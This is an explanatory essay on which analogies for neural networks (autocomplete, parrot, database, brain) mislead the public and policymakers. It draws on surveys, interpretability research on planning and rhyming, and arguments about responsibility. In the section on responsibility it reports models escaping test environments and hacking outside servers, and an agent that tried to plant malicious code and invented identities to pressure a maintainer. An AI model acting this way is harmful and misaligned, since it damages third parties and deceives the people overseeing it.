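# Which explanatory analogies for neural networks mislead policymakers and the public

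## Neural networks, analogies and what the public pictures

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected numerical units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections that carried them, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to other units. Training sets the connection strengths, which engineers call weights or parameters, so no programmer has to write them. The network processes an example, and a training procedure measures how far the output is from the correct one, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network can label photographs or translate between languages, but a person who opens the file of weights finds only a very long list of numbers.

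Since the numbers alone are of so little help in understanding a network, people who describe neural networks to the public use comparisons. They liken a chatbot to autocomplete, a parrot, a lookup table, a brain, or a machine no more mysterious than rolling marbles. An explanatory analogy is a comparison with something familiar that is meant to explain how something unfamiliar works. Autocomplete, parrot and lookup table are deflationary analogies, because they make a network sound simple or trivial. Anthropomorphic language does the opposite by giving a machine human traits such as thinking or wanting.

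Critics say several of these analogies mislead policymakers and the public, though they disagree about which ones. To show that an analogy misleads, critics need evidence that it misdescribes how networks work and separate evidence that hearing it has distorted people's judgement, because an inaccurate analogy may leave listeners no worse off than before.

### How a language model is built

Most of the disputed analogies concern language models, the neural networks inside chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Models differ in how they split text into tokens. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing laypeople the inside of a model.

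The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of units revise these lists, and the calculation at each position can use earlier positions in the text but not later ones. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks one token, either always the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can get different answers. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat window hides this process by presenting the reply as one finished block.

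The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a very large body of text and has to predict each next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Lin (2026) writes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is "not a table of canned completions" but an approximation to how language continues in a given context, although a model can also reproduce some passages word for word.

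In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on people's preferences between answers, or on results that a program can check. Lin stresses that this stage changes the same weights as pretraining did. Many people instead imagine post-training as a removable safety filter on top of a neutral core. Some products do have separate filters, but these are not part of post-training. After post-training, the model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply estimate how a web page would continue.

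Ordinary use does not change a model's weights. When a chatbot seems to remember something about a user, the information comes from earlier text in the same conversation or from notes that the product stores and adds to later prompts. Developers can also run a language model as an agent, in a loop with tools. The software treats certain outputs as commands, such as searching the web or running a program. It carries them out and adds the results to the text for the model's next run. Each run still produces one token, but the sequence of tokens now has effects outside the conversation.

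### What a listener carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) gives the standard account of how analogies work. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They then carry over relations between the objects (the sun is heavier than the planets and attracts them, and they revolve around it) but not attributes such as being hot or yellow. Gentner held that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. Such a relation therefore tends to carry over even if the speaker never mentioned it. A pupil who learns that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun may conclude, without the teacher saying so, that each electron follows a definite path, which quantum mechanics rules out.

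Suppose someone calls a chatbot a database, meaning only that it holds a great deal of information. The listener matches the question with a query and the reply with a stored record. But people also know that somebody entered each record in a database, that the same query returns the same record, that a query with no match returns nothing, and that deleting a record removes it. The listener may conclude that any of these is true of the chatbot too. Such a conclusion, drawn by applying a feature of the familiar thing to the unfamiliar one, is called an invited inference. The speaker has little control over which of these inferences the listener draws. For example, a listener who expects a chatbot to return nothing when it has no matching record will not expect it to invent an answer.

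The conclusions that matter most for policy concern a system's capability (what it can do), its controllability (whether people can predict, correct and stop it) and its risk (how likely it is to cause harm, and how much). These do not always go together, since a very capable system may be easy to stop, and a weak one can do damage if somebody puts it in charge of something important. An analogy may therefore inform a listener about one of them and mislead the listener about another. Comparing a chatbot to a database conveys that it can supply facts on many subjects, but it also suggests that an engineer can correct a mistake by editing an entry, and a network's weights contain no such entries.

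### What people picture

Many people seem to picture something like a database. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the data they released. Asked how an AI chatbot responds to a prompt, 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database, 28% guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% having a human in the background write each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing guessing the next words and 44% the database. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, a third of respondents said that programmers had written down the rules.

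Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust them too much. The database analogy could plausibly invite that inference, but the analysis does not test whether respondents who chose it trust chatbots more than the others do. The scoring is also harsher than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and some respondents may have been inaccurately describing a real part of the product. The answer scored as correct is close to the autocomplete analogy, which also has critics.

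Fixed options can also give people a picture they did not have before. Aji, Amriani and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers*, asked an open question instead. In late 2025, 130 teachers explained in their own words what ChatGPT does between receiving an instruction and giving an answer. About 69% in effect restated the question, saying that it processes the instruction and sends back a response. Only 21.5% described a search of the internet or a database, and fewer than 5% used technical terms. Percentages for American adults and Indonesian teachers can't be compared directly, but the teachers' answers suggest that a good part of Searchlight's 45% may have had no mechanism in mind until they read the questionnaire's options. The lookup picture also appears unprompted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), in which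 52 students explained why chatbots make things up and one wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data".

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the closest later survey to Searchlight's, though the questions differ. The survey was conducted online in July 2026 with 5,154 US adults, using quotas and weights but no random sample. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, respondents got an average of 48% right, roughly what random guessing would give if there were only two possible answers. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. Both surveys suggest that people do not learn how AI works by using it.

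For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They surveyed about a thousand people in each of twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024, through the paid-survey site Prolific. They discarded answers that resembled ChatGPT's and kept 11,790. Software grouped these by similarity of meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

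| Metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Computer | 7% |
| Library | 5% |
| Teacher | 3% |
| Friend | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

*A selection from the 20 dominant metaphors that Cheng and colleagues identified.*

The brain is near the top, but neither autocomplete nor the parrot is among the twenty. One participant described a computer that predicts the next word without understanding anything, but such answers did not form their own group. At least until the summer of 2024, then, most Americans did not use the deflationary analogies that experts argue about.

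To track how human-like the metaphors made AI sound, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI", compared with "it":

A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as anthropomorphic. "AI is a teacher" does, because "he is a teacher" is much more probable than "it is a teacher". Over the period, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by 34%. A similar automatic score for warmth rose by 41%, while the score for competence fell by 8%. Metaphors comparing AI to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines declined. This need not conflict with the 45% who chose the database a year later, since a person can compare AI to a friend and still think it looks things up.

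The metaphors also correlated with attitudes, though less closely than the phrase "strongly predict" in the paper's abstract suggests. The survey month and participants' age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the 20 metaphors raised those figures by 3 and 2 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence brought the totals to 21% and 18%. More than half of the predictive power therefore came from the background variables. "Brain" and "god" were associated with higher trust and "thief" with lower trust, but only 57 people gave a "thief" metaphor. The direction of influence is also unclear, because people who already trust AI will tend to describe it in friendly words, which raise the warmth score. Cheng and colleagues make no causal claim, which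 would need support from experiments that give different people different descriptions.

What people count as AI has narrowed towards the chatbot. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey that asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. The full list in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) puts search engines at 3% and AI agents below 0.5%. First associations cannot show that people have never heard of agents, but they do suggest that people who hear an analogy for "AI" will usually be thinking of a system that answers questions, and hardly ever of one that takes actions. In the same survey, 86% of chatbot users said they use chatbots to search for information, which may help explain why retrieval feels like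 a natural model.

People build folk theories from such material. Lin uses the term for an informal, often partial account that someone relies on to understand a technology and decide how to use it, and notes that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. Searchlight, Pew and Rutgers polled the general adult population, so their figures don't measure legislators' beliefs separately. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups on chatbots and found that laypeople based their theories on their own reading of terms such as "machine learning", what they noticed while using a chatbot, and analogies with familiar objects. These theories shaped how people used the chatbot.

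In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed this in 20 people at a London university who used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a weekend trip. Those who thought Copilot misses details in long prompts split the task into short ones. Others wrote as much as they could because they thought more detailed prompts produced more detailed answers. Some addressed Copilot as they would a person because they believed it responds like one. Participants commonly expected the same question to get the same answer later if Copilot's sources had not changed, which is how a database behaves, not a system that draws tokens at random. Citations made them trust an answer more, yet they felt little need to open the links. The findings rely on participants' explanations of their own habits, and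 some may have come up with a reason for their way of prompting only when the interviewer asked.

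## Three views on which analogies do the harm

Critics of these analogies disagree about which ones do harm. Some expect comparisons to a person or a brain to make people trust neural networks too much. Others expect deflationary analogies, which play down what the networks are, to make people worry too little. A few think both kinds mislead in the same way, by presenting one true feature of a system as the whole of it.

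### Human-like language

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make the broadest case against anthropomorphic language. Emily Bender is a linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the term "stochastic parrots" for language models, and Nanna Inie works at the IT University of Copenhagen. They object to "reasoning" and "hallucinating", and to everyday verbs such as "asked" and "told", which imply that the software understands a question and means its answer. They argue that such words oversell the products, lead people to rely on them too much, and hide the developers' responsibility for what their systems produce.

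The overselling starts with the field's name. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the term as marketing from its first use, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name for their 1956 summer project that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from cybernetics. People now apply the term to programs that predict protein shapes, to chatbots, and to systems whose sellers say they can spot a criminal from a photograph. A listener who thinks these are all one technology may credit the face-reading system with the protein program's successes.

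Bender and Inie trace their complaint to *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the programmer what a piece of code is for, and the computer runs the code the same way whatever the name. McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what researchers hope their code does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to show. He suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

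This rule sets a burden of proof that a program could in principle meet. Bender and Inie are stricter. They hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, so no test result would justify calling it that. McDermott thought that the researcher with the UNDERSTAND loop would mainly fool himself, whereas Bender and Inie worry that such names will mislead the public. Since nobody writes the routines inside a neural network, the names they dispute are mostly for products and outputs, such as "chain of thought" for the intermediate text that some models produce before an answer.

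"Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, shows how a single term might do damage. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, takes up an argument by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A person who hallucinates at times normally perceives the world, so the word suggests that a chatbot normally consults the truth and occasionally slips. But a model produces true and false sentences by the same operation. Someone who expects rare lapses may check fewer answers than someone who knows this. Sinha also concludes that a model has no concept of truth, which does not follow. The same operation can process true and false statements differently within the network, and only examining the network would show whether it does.

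Some evidence suggests that human-like wording creates misplaced trust. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "machine learning". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites studies that link seeing a system as human-like with trusting it inappropriately. But Bender and Inie's most alarming examples, delusions among chatbot users and a correlation between romantic chatbot conversations and depression, come from people who spent time with the products. Long conversations with software that uses "I" and imitates affection expose people to far more human-like wording than a news report in which a model "thinks".

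### Who is responsible

The argument about responsibility does not depend on any claim about trust. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, applies it to law. The sentence "AI makes a decision" merges two events, since software first produces an output, such as a score, and an institution then acts on it. People chose the training data, the objective and the threshold, and chose to use the score at all. Someone who is wrongly refused a public benefit needs to know who made those choices, but the sentence leaves them out. Brookings would therefore use "decide" only for what a person or institution does.

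Human-like verbs can also leave a requirement too vague to enforce. Brookings cites a government contract for a system that can "see an apple". A useful contract would state the image conditions and the acceptable error rate. The commentary concedes, however, that many US state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. Where a law does that, a human-like verb elsewhere probably does little harm. The objection applies more strongly to news reports and to laws that assign no duties.

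In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of closed environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked other companies' servers. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue AI agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. Headlines in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* also described OpenAI's models as going rogue. In *The System From Nowhere*, an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio objects that this description leaves out OpenAI's removal of the model's cybersecurity blocks and its use of a test machine with a live network connection.

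Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, calls such language convenient for the companies, because people seem less responsible if the public thinks agents act on their own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". But that description would not fit another case Ahmed reports, in which an agent tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute said that the deception arose without specific prompting. A regulator who hears only that the model went rogue, or only that it followed instructions, will miss either the company's decisions or the conduct that nobody requested.

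### Deflationary analogies

People who blame deflationary analogies start from cases like that one. They fear that someone who thinks of a neural network as a parrot or a phone keyboard will not expect such behaviour.

The philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) that the parrot analogy no longer suits language models that write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves, though they accept that it suited earlier ones. They do not claim that these models understand anything. A parrot is both different from a human speaker and far less able, and the analogy conveys both ideas to listeners, but a system can work in a fundamentally different way from a person without being worse at the task.

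Kempt and Lavie infer from this a danger to the public. People who know little about language models and rely on the parrot analogy might underestimate the models, and so be more exposed to the risks of using them. The analogy might also reduce demand for regulation, since few people would want strict rules for a parrot. Kempt and Lavie offer this as a possibility and present no data.

It is doubtful that low estimates of what these systems can do lead to weak demand for rules. People also want rules for weak systems when employers or governments rely on them too heavily. The parrot paper was a warning about the dangers of large language models, and Brookings calls for more precise law while describing those models as producing likely next outputs without understanding. A deflationary picture may therefore change which rules people ask for more than how many. It could draw attention to biased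 or unreliable decisions and away from the danger of systems escaping control, which would still matter a great deal if that danger is real.

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argues that the left is already neglecting AI. He quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "word guessing program", and finds similar lines in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*. He thinks writers who believe this description settles what AI can do have no reason to prepare for it, because "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done" except to say so. He compares them with people who once dismissed climate change because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is right, but it doesn't show how much infrared radiation the gas absorbs. "It only predicts the next token" likewise describes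 a mechanism without showing how much it can do.

Kagan-Kans chose his quotations to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. His own reporting also suggests that the political damage is limited. He finds left-of-centre politicians more alert to AI's dangers than the magazines are. Senator Bernie Sanders warns of those dangers, and the New York legislator Alex Bores hears from constituents who are worried rather than dismissive. The survey by Cheng and colleagues also suggests limited damage, since few Americans described AI in deflationary terms. If deflation has weakened demand for regulation, it has probably done so by influencing people who write about AI and their readers.

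In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper calls the next-word description of language models "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are seldom strictly false but leave well-informed readers with the wrong idea. She asked GPT-2, an old model that had only been through pretraining, who was president in 1880, and it continued her sentence with invented history. Current chatbots answer the question because post-training has changed how they respond to questions. Piper thinks the description sounds technical enough to let readers dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings that AI might act against human interests. She adds that people can abandon it without siding with the industry, and that opponents of AI would fight it better if they understood it.

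In his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned against seeing AI as only a tool. He described a child who sees a shape in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. He said that people who look at AI find a real creature, and that some are spending heavily to persuade everyone that it is "just a tool". He told the audience that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real".

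"Creature" is the kind of word Bender and Inie object to, and Clark's company benefits if people think its products are extraordinary. But he said his policy views do not depend on whether the systems are self-aware. He is frightened by behaviour that developers can neither fully explain nor predict. He also urged the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, child safety and misaligned systems. Human-like language therefore need not shift responsibility away from companies if the speaker also states the companies' obligations.

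### A true feature taken for the whole

Lin finds that people who use deflationary slogans and people who use anthropomorphic language make the same mistake of reading too much into a real feature of language models. The slogans treat next-token prediction as a complete account, which leaves out what a model can do once developers have trained it further and connected it to tools. Those who use anthropomorphic language take a model's ability to carry out tasks that used to require a person as evidence of beliefs and desires. Lin adds that several slogans began as careful arguments with a limited scope. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of scale, data and social harm, and it became a folk theory when people repeated it as a general account of what the systems are.

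Lin looks for the consequences in academic publishers' rules on AI. SAGE, for example, warns authors that a model may reproduce significant chunks of existing text without citation. That can happen, but Lin thinks the wording reinforces the idea that a model is a lookup table and plays down a more common problem, the uncredited paraphrase of somebody's argument. An analogy could lead rule-makers to guard against the wrong problem in this way, but the example doesn't prove that this happened, because SAGE may have had ordinary copyright reasons for its warning.

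Salvaggio (2026), a critic of AI, takes a similar position in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He begins by granting that the technology is advancing, and in particular that agents can now write code and keep rewriting it until it works. He keeps the "stochastic parrot" analogy, writing that "the frame holds," and extends it to a "stochastic flock" of models that act on one another's outputs. But he rejects the idea that critics must deny the systems' usefulness. Their objections on bias, labour, energy and accountability never depended on the systems being useless.

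Usefulness makes some of these problems worse, because people start using software faster than anyone can review it. Salvaggio imagines a household budget program that works for the single man who had it made but causes overdraft fees for a single mother who borrows it. This fills a gap in Kagan-Kans's argument, which moves quickly from the claim that AI is capable to the conclusion that its critics have missed the point.

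Bender was not persuaded. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio recounts that she objected to his first sentence, asking which systems he meant and how he had measured "advancing". He replied that he meant large language models, and that the advance was in marketing and the user's experience. He conceded more in his essay, where he also told readers to expect "true advances in the models". He has nevertheless become reluctant to use the parrot analogy for agents. After defending it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco, he concluded that people who hear the phrase often stop listening.

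### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give present harms relative to future ones. The rest is about five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

Kagan-Kans quotes Bender's position that training on linguistic form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". No test score could refute that, because it follows from her definition of meaning. Researchers can test narrower claims by giving models problems unlike any in the training data. They can also look inside a network for numbers that track some fact about the world, then change those numbers and see whether the model's answers change to match.

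To settle the dispute over how much a network stores, researchers need to compare its outputs with its training text, which is difficult when developers keep that text secret. They can find word-for-word copying by searching for matching passages. To detect looser kinds of storage, they can alter a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, then check whether the network still gives it.

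Mathematics can partly answer whether simple parts limit the whole. Kempt and Lavie cite a result that the type of network behind today's language models can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps than if it must answer in a single pass. Such a proof shows what some setting of the weights could do, but only tests of trained models can show whether training has found such a setting.

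Sinha thinks that likening neural networks to the brain falsely equates statistical optimisation with biological thought. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander responds to the deflationary slogans by arguing that people are predictors too, because they predict what their senses will deliver next. Sinha and Alexander may be describing different levels. Scientists can compare how brains and networks learn, or record the activity of both as they process the same sentences, but a match in one respect doesn't establish a match in others. Anyone who draws a conclusion from the likeness has to show that it depends on a feature brains and networks really share.

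To find out whether wording changes judgements, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups the same facts in different words. If Bender and Inie are right, people who read a description of the system in human terms should trust it more and blame its developers less. If Kempt and Lavie are right, people who read a description comparing it to a parrot should expect less of it and support regulating it less. Both predictions could be true. To support claims about policy, the experiments would also need to include officials or legislators and check whether the effect lasts beyond the session.

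## Autocomplete: what predicting the next word does and does not limit

Phone keyboards and search boxes suggest ways to finish what someone is typing. People who call a chatbot autocomplete mean that it does the same on a larger scale. No other deflationary analogy has a firmer technical basis. Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to each next token, and a chatbot still generates its replies one token at a time. Critics of the analogy accept both facts but dispute the conclusion that a system trained to predict text can only produce text that sounds likely.

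### How training scores a prediction

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She filled the kettle to make some tea", and the model has processed it as far as "some". Here are invented probabilities for four possible next tokens.

| Candidate | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| coffee | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| soup | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| noise | 0.01 | 4.61 |

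The pretraining penalty, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. Here that token is "tea", so the loss is 0.51. If it had been "noise", the loss would have been nine times as large. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the score of "tea" and lower the score of every other token in proportion to its probability, so the score of "coffee" drops more than the score of "noise".

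Other sentences in the training text will begin in much the same way but end with coffee instead of tea. The average loss over all of them is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows. If tea follows six times in ten, the best probability for it is 0.60. The loss formula has no term for truth, and a model can lower its loss by making a widely repeated falsehood probable. People who call chatbots autocomplete are right to stress this.

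Producing text one token at a time is less of a restriction than it sounds. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. Anyone who had probabilities for every possible passage, however obtained, could therefore convert them into next-token probabilities without losing information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the autocomplete description no more significant, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They do not consider computation, however. A network does a limited amount of calculation in each run, and some tokens may need more.

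### What good prediction requires

A simple phone keyboard can make useful suggestions by counting which words have most often followed the last two or three. Counting fails when the next word depends on a fact or a calculation. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling et al., 2025) gives the examples "2 + 2 =" and "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next token is an arithmetic task in the first example and a logical task in the second. The training text contains a vast number of such passages, and a model that can do the sums will have a lower prediction error than one that can't. Training therefore favours weights that let the model keep track of what the text is about, wherever this improves its predictions.

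This argument shows what training rewards, but a network may still find a shortcut or fail to learn the task. Researchers have to look inside a particular network to find out what it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They built a more readable approximation of the network from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced an output, then checked their findings by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original model.

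When the model added 36 and 59, one of the active features responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where nothing indicated that addition was needed. An observation had begun at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. To predict the year, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

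Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so an account that mentions only word associations would describe part of what happened but omit the step through Texas.

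Games offer a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the network should track. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) summarise earlier studies in which networks trained on the board game Othello developed internal representations of the board that researchers could manipulate. Evidence that a network tracks a board or a sum does not settle whether it grasps meaning.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

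Sometimes the right next token depends on a token that comes later. In a LessWrong discussion of the Anthropic study *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the study's researchers gave the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin its answer with "An" rather than "A", the model must already have information about the word "astronomer".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, choose "a" or "an" to fit a noun they have not yet written. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features that represented the coming noun, the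 models became worse at choosing "an" where it was needed. Strengthening those features fivefold corrected many of the models' mistakes.

Writing a rhyming line requires the model to look further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" at the line break also changed the ending, but injecting it elsewhere in the prompt had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

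TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* contrasted the finding with the view that AI models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The injection test shows that the model can write towards a word that researchers put there, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model does so unaided. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because the model is closed.

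Researchers have looked for planning in open models, with mixed results. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activity as it processed the end of a new first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed at all, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, even at 1 billion parameters.

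That conclusion depends on what counts as a plan. In most of these models, the intervention worked well only at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. A model without any plan could use that word only when producing the rhyme, and altering the word's internal representation would still change the rhyme. Ma and Rui tested for this by replacing a model's internal state at one position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But replacing the state there redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, at best 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

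Hanna and Ameisen also found less planning in couplets than in the choice between "a" and "an". They could change the rhyme in the larger Qwen models, but the words leading up to it did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected a rhyme word at the line break, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller than Claude and he had to identify features differently.

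Anthropic has since found the same behaviour in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using another method. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put the model's internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 had written the line. Anthropic warns that these descriptions are sometimes false, so they are best treated as supporting evidence.

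Some language models prepare a rhyme before they write the line, so predicting the next token does not prevent a model from taking later words into account. But at least one model with 70 billion parameters seems not to prepare rhymes this way. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the ability varies between models because, in pretraining, a model receives the correct next token whatever it predicted, so it never has to continue from its own bad choice. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own output, as it does in much of post-training.

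### Training on results

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, while some kinds of post-training reward it for being right, even if nobody has written the solution down. Kempt and Lavie describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer or its intermediate steps. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 gives the correct answer, 408, in one attempt out of twenty. Training makes the tokens in that attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less so, until the model usually answers 408.

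After reinforcement learning, a model still gives a probability for each next token, but that probability partly reflects what has led to correct answers. "It produces likely text" is still true, but only because training has changed which text is likely. This training has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. It also needs a reliable way to check answers, which exists for sums and much computer code but not for whether a policy proposal is wise. Where developers train on people's preferences instead, a model may learn to produce answers that people like.

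Tools change what a model can do even when its weights stay the same. Lin cites GeneGPT, an early system that connected a code-writing model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An agent can also respond to the error message when its program crashes, whereas a phone keyboard gets no such information about the world.

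In 2026 AI systems produced mathematics that was more than merely plausible. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize problems then open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the result establishes two of the statements in the official problem, showing that a fluid that starts smooth and at rest can blow up in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof. OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, says that the agents took about 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs,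 and verifying it took another 17 hours.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after he announced it.

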